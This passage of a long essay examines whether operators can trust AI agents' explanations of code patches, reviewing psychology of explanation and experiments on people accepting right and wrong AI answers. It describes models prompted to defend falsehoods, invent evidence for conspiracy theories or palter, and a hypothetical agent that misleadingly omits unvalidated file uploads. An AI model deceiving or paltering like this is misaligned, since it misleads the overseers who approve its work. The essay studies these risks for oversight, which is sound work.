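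Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, found the same preference in 233 American adults, who rated the simpler explanation about 36 points higher on a 100-point scale. A gap of 27 points remained after accounting for the participants' own estimates of how common the diseases were and how often they caused the symptoms. But the preference varies with how the causes combine, and *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (544 participants) found that one arrangement reversed it. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (1,312 participants), just calling an explanation "simplest" could bias people's choices, although this bias was weaker when the material was familiar and less mathematical.

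A simpler explanation is more likely to be true when the possible causes are independent and about equally rare, and when it accounts for *all* the facts. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) illustrates this with a plane crash. Suppose that the landing system, the wings and the engine each fail independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A landing-system failure is then 1,000 times as probable as a joint failure of wings and engine. But suppose that black smoke also came from the engine before the crash. If a landing-system failure would produce both the smoke and the crash only once in 10,000 times, and the joint failure would always produce them, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the joint failure. People seem to have some sense of these conditions when they use simplicity to judge explanations. In *Simplicity is Used to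 Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, with 766 participants, relying on simplicity was associated with slower but more accurate judgments, and people generally combined it with information about probabilities.

### Coherence with what the listener believes

People find a claim more believable when it fits a story or pattern they already have in mind. Lombrozo cites research in which jury decisions depended on whether witnesses appeared in random order or in an order that formed a causal story. She also cites a finding that people judge a statement more probable if it has the same explanation as a statement they have just read. People could therefore more readily believe an agent that justifies patch after patch by saying that the program validates every input, whether or not the claim is true of the latest patch.

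How well coherence indicates truth depends on whether the listener's existing beliefs are true. An engineer who knows the upload code is right to distrust an explanation that contradicts it. But if she wrongly believes that uploads go through validation, a false explanation will fit her beliefs and a true warning will not. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) gives the example of Ptolemy and Copernicus, who were equally sure of conflicting views. Ptolemy thought it pointless to look for other causes of falling once it was clear that the earth lay at the centre of the universe. Copernicus, who put the sun there, wrote that "the mind shudders" at the alternatives.

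### Detail

Longer explanations satisfy people more. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found this among 322 people who judged explanations of psychological findings. Extra detail can even make an event seem more probable, which is a mistake in logic because every added detail is one more thing that has to be true. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that Lombrozo describes, people thought it more probable that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations with it than that the United States would break off relations at all.

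People who prefer simple explanations mostly want few *unexplained* causes, as Vrantsidis and Lombrozo note. An explanation that traces everything to one fault and then describes that fault at length can therefore satisfy both a preference for simplicity and a preference for detail.

Irrelevant detail can also make a bad explanation more convincing. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes the original 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which participants rated explanations of psychological phenomena. Good explanations gave a mechanism, and bad ones only restated the finding. Half of each kind also contained an irrelevant remark about the brain. According to Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, people recognized the bad explanations when the remark was missing, but rated them higher when it was there. Students of cognitive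 neuroscience made the same mistake, while experts seemed unaffected.

Later work found that the effect is mild on average and varies a great deal across 60 experiments in 28 publications. It is stronger when people rate their satisfaction than when they give jury verdicts or say how convincing something is. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* finds little support for the related idea that brain *images* are especially persuasive. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues had 255 people compare good and bad explanations side by side. Most chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

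Technical detail is evidence that an explanation is true when only someone who knows the subject could supply it, or when the listener can check it. For example, if an agent names the function that validates uploads, the listener can check whether that function does so.

### Fluency and confidence

Some of the preference for simple explanations may be a preference for explanations that are easy to take in. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* found that the preference disappeared when the complex explanation had a more accessible description, or after people had seen several similar problems, although the number of causes stayed the same. It also found no bias towards simplicity in people's estimates of prior probability, where Lombrozo had placed the bias. Ease of reading is a reasonable sign of quality when a writer has to understand the subject to write clearly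 about it. It is a much weaker sign for an operator whose agent writes as smoothly about code it hasn't read as about code it has.

Confidence is a better sign, but a weak one. Trout describes a study in which people named the more frequent cause of death and stated the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time, and at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, 85 to 90 percent. The more confident answers were more often correct, but far less often than the odds implied. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that answers people held with complete certainty were wrong about 20 percent of the time, and that people were willing to bet money on them. In their own experiments, writing down reasons *against* an answer made confidence more realistic.

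These people were judging their own answers. A listener who relies on a speaker's confidence adopts the speaker's errors of this kind. She also needs the speaker's tone to vary with how sure the speaker is, and an agent's tone may not do this.

### The mere presence of a reason

People may accept an explanation just because it has the form of one. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this at a university copying machine in New York. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which Langer and colleagues called *placebic*, after *placebo*. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and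 large if the experimenter had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but for large ones it worked no better than giving no reason, a result that popular accounts often leave out. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, adds that the data are too noisy to support much. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people, so the gain of 33 percentage points from an empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. The difference between the gains for small and large favours is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19.

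Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the experiment with different reasons and found that people paid attention to the content of the reasons. They complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Two further studies also failed to reproduce the original result, though Folkes did not use exactly the same wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Letting a stranger go first takes little effort and doesn't require believing anything. An operator who approves a routine patch while busy may be in a similar state of mind, but the copier experiment is weak evidence that she would *believe* an empty explanation.

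The evidence that explaining a claim raises belief in it is stronger. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after they had to explain how it might be true or imagine that it was. Koehler proposes that people explain a claim by temporarily assuming it and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do so, they see the problem in terms of that claim and look less hard for alternatives. Tešić and Hahn report a similar effect when people are given an explanation, which is closer to the operator's position.

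It is sensible to ask how well a claim explains the evidence, but that leaves out how well the evidence would fit if the claim were false. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people became less biased when they also explained a second possible outcome, provided they found it plausible. Before she decides, an operator could do the same by writing down how the patch might be unsafe.

### Overrating one's own understanding

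In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step accounts of how some of these devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. The drop was much smaller or absent for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots, so people were not just overconfident in general. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate of how well one can explain something the *illusion of explanatory depth*. One cause they suggest is that people mistake seeing or naming the parts of a device for knowing how the parts work together.

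An operator who has read that "the validator sanitises each field before the query runs" can name the parts without necessarily understanding how they work. She could test her understanding by describing, step by step, what happens to a malformed file. If she gets stuck, she accepted the explanation for some reason other than following the mechanism.

### When the neater explanation is false

Suppose an online shop's checkout page is slow and its confirmation emails aren't arriving. The agent says an overloaded database is causing both problems. In fact, a large banner image is slowing the page and the mail provider is holding back the emails. Either explanation would account for both problems. According to past records, the database is overloaded on 2 days in 100, banners slow the page on 20, and the provider holds back emails on 30. If the banner and email problems are independent, they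 coincide on 6 days in 100, so the two-cause explanation is three times as probable as the agent's. An operator who knows these separate figures but has the 4-to-1 preference for a single cause that Lombrozo measured will still favour the agent's explanation, by 4 to 3.

*Inference to the best explanation* means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. In his book *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), Peter Lipton distinguishes two senses of "best". The *likeliest* explanation is the one most probably true, while the *loveliest* is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. If "best" meant only "likeliest", the rule would amount to inferring what is probably true, with no guidance on how to find it. Lipton therefore argues that people use loveliness to judge likeliness, and that it is a reasonably good guide. In the second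 edition, he adds that explanatory considerations can help people estimate the probabilities used in Bayes' rule, which is close to what Vrantsidis and Lombrozo later observed.

In the shop, the database explanation is lovelier but less likely than the other. Lipton can accept this, because loveliness can be a good guide to truth and still be wrong in a particular case. But his view requires lovelier explanations to be true more often over many cases. He himself raises the objection that they might not be, and names it after Voltaire, who mocked the idea that we live in the best of all possible worlds. The operator needs to know whether lovelier explanations from *this agent* are true more often, and a good record for lovely explanations in physics doesn't show that.

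Trout is much more pessimistic. He argues that the feeling of understanding comes largely from overconfidence and from *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that one could have predicted it. In one study, people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their estimates three to six months after the trips, 84 percent showed the bias. Trout suggests that people also use the feeling as a cue to stop looking. For example, the operator sees one cause explain two problems, feels that she understands, and doesn't check the mail log.

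This describes the failure in the shop well, but Trout goes further and denies that the feeling is even positively correlated with accurate explanation. His own figures on confidence don't support that, since people were right more often when they were more confident. The figures show that the feeling is badly calibrated, but it can still carry some information. His historical examples, from alchemy to the theory of humours, show that the feeling often accompanies error, without showing how often it accompanies accurate explanations.

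Bas van Fraassen objects in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that people can only choose the best of the explanations they have, and these may be a bad lot. Suppose the agent offers the operator two candidates, an overloaded database and an attack by hackers. If the real cause is neither, she can compare them carefully, correctly prefer the database, and still be wrong. Lombrozo's participants didn't face this problem because their instructions listed all the known causes. Lipton replied that scientists can rank theories reliably only if most of their background beliefs are true, and that people with such beliefs are also likely to think of true theories. That reply helps an operator less, because she ranks candidates that the agent has chosen. Trout sides with van Fraassen on this point, and holds that a good explanation is usually approximately true and more than the best of a "rotten lot".

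William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that explanatoriness adds no evidence of its own. Let H be a hypothesis, O the observed facts, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. They claim that

P(H | O and E) = P(H | O)

In the shop example, H is the overloaded database and O is the slow page together with the missing emails. If there are only two possible explanations, the probability of H based on the records is 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25 percent. Learning that an overloaded database would explain both problems does not change this probability, because the records already include the days when it caused both.

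Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied in 2014 that explanatoriness can matter without changing a probability, by making it more *resilient*, meaning less likely to shift when new evidence comes in. Suppose two operators both give the database explanation a probability of 25 percent. One relies on a short list of incidents, while the other also knows how an overload delays pages and emails. A single odd incident should move the first operator more than the second. Roche and Sober answered that resilience differs from evidence that H is true. The two sides can agree about the shop, since resilience leaves the probability at 25 percent. Their dispute matters more when an operator has no records and must estimate the probability from the explanation itself. She then learns something if an explanation fails to account for the facts, but here both explanations account for them.

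### How well people judge other people's reasons

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber take a more favourable view of listeners. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and for evaluating what others say. On their account, people are lazy and biased when they produce reasons but fairly demanding when they judge other people's. If listeners could not tell good reasons from bad ones, they would gain nothing by listening to arguments, and speakers would stop offering them.

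One of their main examples is a puzzle with four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and people must say which cards they need to turn over to test it. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about one person in ten finds this answer alone, but most small groups find it after a discussion, because a member who sees why the 7 matters can usually convince the rest. In a 2016 experiment by Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, people gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and later saw one of their own arguments presented as someone else's. Among those who didn't notice the switch, more than half rejected the argument, and they rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer.

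Folkes's copier experiments and the side-by-side comparisons by Weisberg and colleagues also suggest that people respond to the content of reasons. So in ordinary life persuasive arguments are probably true more often than unpersuasive ones. The strength of this correlation depends on the setting. People solving the card puzzle have everything they need to check an argument, whereas an operator may never have seen the code that an explanation describes. In a group someone usually argues the other side, and people who know each other lose credibility when their arguments turn out to be bad. The correlation also depends on speakers having had little chance to learn which false arguments persuade a particular audience.

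In the shop, if a colleague suspected the mail provider, they could show the operator the queue of held-back emails, and she would probably change her mind. If the agent is the only one offering explanations, she has to think of checking the queue herself.

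## Experiments on people judging explanations of right and wrong answers

To measure how strongly a person's acceptance indicates that an answer is right, an experiment has to show people both right and wrong answers. It also has to compare answers with and without explanations, because people who accept a wrong answer with an explanation might have accepted it anyway.

Early studies of explainable AI mostly tested whether people made better decisions when an AI explained itself, and often they did. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in each of these studies the AI would have done better alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51 percent alone and 75 percent with an AI that explained itself, while the AI scored 87 percent alone. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with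 it more often raises their score, even if it doesn't help them see its mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation also highlighted words supporting the opposite answer. This fits Hirt and Markman's finding that explaining a second outcome reduces bias.

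### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. The participants didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer appeared by itself or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for right and wrong answers from the same prompt, so they looked alike. In the table, an answer from Theta counts as accepted if the participant's final answer matched it.

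| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

An explanation without sources raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5, a difference that Kim and colleagues report was not significant. People still accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so acceptance was slight evidence against an answer. The choice of questions probably explains this. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible from the start.

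Explanations also made people less likely to have follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, participants had a follow-up question for 71 percent of right answers and 65 percent of wrong ones. With an explanation, they had one for 28 percent, whether the answer was right or wrong. An operator who has no more questions after reading an explanation loses one of her chances to find an error.

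Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar rise in acceptance of a model's own mistakes. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. All of them saw predictions by the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

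People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but they did not become more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy did not improve because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Participants who saw predictions without explanations followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones, but this difference was smaller with explanations. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

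The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, raised agreement less than the neutral ones did and slowed people down. Cai and colleagues had also found that deliberate persuasion worked no better than plain explanation on the AI judges they tested.

### Systems prompted to defend a falsehood

GPT-4o explained its own predictions. Other researchers have prompted models to defend false claims in order to study how people respond to explanations that support a wrong answer.

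In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason. The early language model GPT-3 had written the reasons by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because" for true and false headlines alike. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), reports that 289 participants saw only labels and 300 also saw explanations, half of which were deceptive. An explanation counted as deceptive if it defended the wrong verdict, whatever GPT-3 represented as true.

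One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour, named its campaign and listed Raleigh among the stops. Readers could not check these details during the experiment.

Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The labels therefore accounted for about 70 percent of each total change.

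Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison (specified it before collecting the data). Deceptive explanations could produce larger changes even if people accepted both kinds equally often, because someone who already leans towards the truth has little room to move further in that direction. If she rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise her rating by only 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3.

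Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, largely avoided this problem by recruiting undecided people. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. They then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91 percent of the theories in the first three studies as false.

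In the first study, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The sizes of the increase and decrease did not differ significantly for either version, so the truth had no clear advantage on average.

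Large changes of mind did happen more often when the model argued the side that was usually true. In the first study, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. The researchers first noticed this pattern after the fact, but found it again in the fourth study. It suggests that an operator's shift from doubt to near certainty is better evidence that the agent is right than a small shift in its favour.

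In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11.0. The increase was small partly because the model did not argue for the theory in 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Even when the model complied, its arguments had only 64 percent of their earlier effect.

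The instruction reduced the share of plainly false claims in arguments for conspiracy theories from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Some of what remained was *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. In all three studies, belief in the theories rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The agent that tells the operator about validation on the order form but leaves out the file uploads is also paltering, and checking each of its sentences would not reveal the omission.

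The fourth study compared four of the most advanced models at the time, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A model's effect on belief in a falsehood therefore depends heavily on whether it follows instructions to argue for it.

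Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people who would post in favour of them by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for the theories, they increased that share by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Approving a claim is also an act, so an operator may likewise be slower to approve a claim than to believe it. However, these participants only said what they would post, and approving a patch may not feel like a public statement.

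People also accepted corrections. In the first study, the participants who had heard arguments for a theory then learned that the model might have misled them, and a second model corrected the false claims in another conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The second model had the full transcript and instructions to find the falsehoods, whereas an operator usually hears from only one agent.

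### Mistakes that show in the text

Unlike the invented bus tour, some mistakes can be spotted from the explanation alone. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one wrong answer was "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred only in the explanations for certain questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

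A reader can also notice when the reasons don't support the conclusion. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true while the AI's verdict was false. For example, GPT-3's defense of a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand was that Newsmax had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand. Deceptive explanations for false headlines produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower when they were invalid than when they were valid. For true headlines, the difference was similar but not significant. Some participants therefore seem to have followed the argument, which is more than the copier experiment by Langer and colleagues would suggest.

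If people are better at checking reasoning than facts, explanations should help most when the reader has all the information she needs in front of her. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two such tasks. In the visual task, 100 university students worked out the missing panel in grids of shapes, and in the verbal task, 80 students answered LSAT logic questions. Each student answered ten items, and the AI was wrong on four of them. Each group of 20 students had a different kind of support. The table shows how often students chose the AI's answer when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

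| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | AI right: chose its answer | AI wrong: found the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual | AI's probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Verbal | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Verbal | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Verbal | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Verbal | AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

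On the visual puzzles, students who saw explanations recovered from 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent. The differences in recovery between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving network, so the groups also saw answers from different models. Students with any kind of AI support did much better than those with none, but no kind of support was significantly better than another.

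On the verbal questions, AI explanations improved both measures. Students with these explanations got 72.5 percent of the questions right, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only the AI's answer and 60 percent for the AI alone. No other kind of support that Cohen and colleagues tested on these questions made students more accurate than the AI. The exact acceptance rate for wrong answers is unknown, because some students may have rejected the AI's wrong answer and then chosen another wrong one. It was at most 52.5 percent, so the acceptance ratio was at least 1.7, well above any in Kim and colleagues' table.

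The groups were small, and the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one may be a copying error. Separate pairwise tests support the gain in accuracy, but the evidence that students recovered from more errors is weaker.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations work better for verbal puzzles than for puzzles about shapes, because readers can compare each step directly with the question instead of first translating sentences into a picture. But the tasks also differed in the models and the quality of the explanations, so the experiment can't show that the match between words and task caused the difference in results. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence. Cohen and colleagues reused Bansal's expert explanations, which helped less than ChatGPT-5's. Better explanations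 may therefore account for part of the improvement.

### Facts that the reader has to know or look up

Readers can sometimes look up a fact they can't judge from the text. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when answers came without an explanation, adding links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2 to 73.4 percent. Of the four conditions, sources alone gave the highest ratio of right-answer acceptance to wrong-answer acceptance, but at a ratio of 1.08, acceptance was still weak evidence that an answer was right. When Theta also gave an explanation, participants accepted more right and wrong answers, and the ratio fell to 1.04.

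Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and participants used the links in only about a quarter of the cases where they had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. The links all led to real and relevant pages, but an agent's references may not.

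Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. The students' diagnostic accuracy was 21 percent without an AI explanation, 23 percent with a correct one, which was not a significant improvement, and 9 percent with a misleading one, which was a significant drop. Correct and misleading explanations raised the students' confidence by about the same amount.

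Feeling knowledgeable about a topic doesn't protect people from deceptive explanations as well as actual knowledge does. Danry and colleagues found that, among participants who saw deceptive explanations for false headlines, those who rated their own knowledge of the topic higher believed the headlines slightly more. Scores on a test of the tendency to reflect before answering made no significant difference. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, more educated participants were only a little harder to persuade. None of these studies measured expertise in the particular subject. The engineer who wrote the upload code would probably recognise a false statement about it, but nobody in these experiments was in a comparable position.

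### The effect of the advice alone

People often follow an AI's answer before they have seen any reason for it. In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues gave 27 students visual puzzles and showed them the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards, to separate the effects of the two. The explanation was either a written rationale or a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. The students solved 37.0 percent of the puzzles correctly at first, 49.8 percent after seeing the answer and 48.8 percent after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but it rose significantly after the explanation.

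*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how wrong advice affects people's willingness to answer questions. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the AI's answers would nearly always be wrong. They compared people who could get AI advice with people who couldn't, so the results show the effect of the advice as a whole, not the effect of adding reasons to it.

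In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent of the time when it was available. In a replication, the rates were 44 and 3 percent. In another experiment, participants with access to AI were right less often than those without it (10 percent versus 28 percent) but were more confident on average (76 versus 30 on a 100-point scale).

Performance improved a little when participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. They asked the AI for advice less often, and the accuracy of those with access to it rose from 10 to 17 percent. Those with access still declined to answer only 2 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for people without AI. In a later experiment that reminded participants of the payments before every question, these rates were 8 and 41 percent. The effect was much the same when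 the advice appeared unrequested.

Nearly all the advice in these experiments was wrong, so they cannot show whether people would have accepted right advice more often, and they give no likelihood ratio. They show that an operator who can ask an agent is much less likely to say that she doesn't know. If she approves a patch that she would otherwise have admitted she couldn't judge, her approval counts as an acceptance even though she knows no more about the code.

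### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to trace a result to a single cause.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Share of wrong answers | Where the wrong answers came from | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanations and sources | 50% | ChatGPT, prompted to defend them | Consistency, and sources if shown |
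| Marusich and colleagues | Explanations and their style | About 30% | GPT-4o's own mistakes | Facts about the person, but not the outcome |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual | Kind of support | 40% | The models' own mistakes | The puzzle, after turning words into shapes |
| Cohen and colleagues, verbal | Kind of support | 40% | ChatGPT-5's own mistakes | Each step, against the question |
| Danry and colleagues | Explanations, honest or deceptive | About 50% | GPT-3, prompted to defend them | Logic, but not facts |
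| Costello and colleagues | Which side the AI argued | About half the conversations | Models with instructions to persuade | Mostly logic |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Whether AI advice was available | Nearly all | Questions chosen to cause mistakes | Only their own memory of the film |

Whether readers could check the explanation seems to matter most. Explanations helped most clearly in the verbal task, where the question contained everything needed to test the reasoning. When explanations relied on outside facts, people usually accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment made some of those facts checkable and improved the ratio of accepted right answers to accepted wrong ones, but only a little because few people used them.

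A system's explanations can do harm even when nobody has told it to mislead, as GPT-4o's mistakes did in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. A system told to mislead can also choose whatever evidence will persuade, including invented evidence. This freedom matters, because false persuasion lost about two thirds of its effect when Costello and colleagues told the same model to be accurate. An agent that tries to be truthful will probably mislead an operator less than one that doesn't, but the operator will still accept some of its honest mistakes.

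The share of wrong answers largely determines whether explanations seem to help overall. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations without sources raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, explanations would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 70 percent of the answers were wrong. Among the medical students, correct explanations raised accuracy by 2 points and misleading ones lowered it by 12, so explanations would reduce overall accuracy if more than about 14 percent were misleading. The 2-point gain was not statistically significant, so the 14 percent figure is very uncertain. If 40 percent of answers were wrong, as in Cohen and colleagues' tasks, explanations would raise accuracy by about 5 points on Kim and colleagues' questions and lower it by about 4 points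 among the medical students.

If an operator's agent is wrong about one patch in twenty, both sets of figures imply that explanations will make her decisions more accurate overall but lead her to catch fewer of the bad patches.

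## Whether an explanation states what the agent believes

An operator who accepted every true explanation and rejected every false one would still not know whether the agent believed what it told her. Premise 2, that the agent believes what it says, therefore needs separate evidence. What counts as evidence depends on what it means for an agent to believe something.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

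Friedl and colleagues note that some philosophers define belief by what a mind represents internally and others by how the believer behaves. Ward and colleagues' *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) defines belief by behaviour. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule summarise that definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it observed that the statement is false.

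An engineer could apply this definition to the patch by giving a copy of the agent a log in which a malformed upload reaches the database. If the copy adds a check for uploads that the original left out, then the original acted as though the program validates every input, and by this definition it believed so. If the copy submits the same patch with the same sentence, its behaviour doesn't reveal any belief about validation.

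The engineer has to test the agent on an action that depends on the belief. An agent that only wants approval might submit the same patch whatever it believes about uploads. She would learn more by asking it to get a malicious file into a test version of the program, because an agent that believes uploads skip validation would probably try the upload form first. Evans and colleagues similarly expect that a good method of ascribing beliefs to a system would predict what the system does when it acts competently.

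Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether degrees of belief predict what language models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts. One asked for a probability, two for a rating on a five-step scale, and 13 for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then estimated a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief about the case, that could account for all 16 answers. For the decisions, they assumed that

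logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) equals −α ÷ β. If a prompt tells the model to act whenever the probability exceeds 10 percent, this should happen at z = 0.1.

In the most capable models, the z inferred from some answers predicted the others well. It ranked roughly 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. They also often needed a stronger belief to say yes when a prompt presented the decision as a bet with equivalent stakes.

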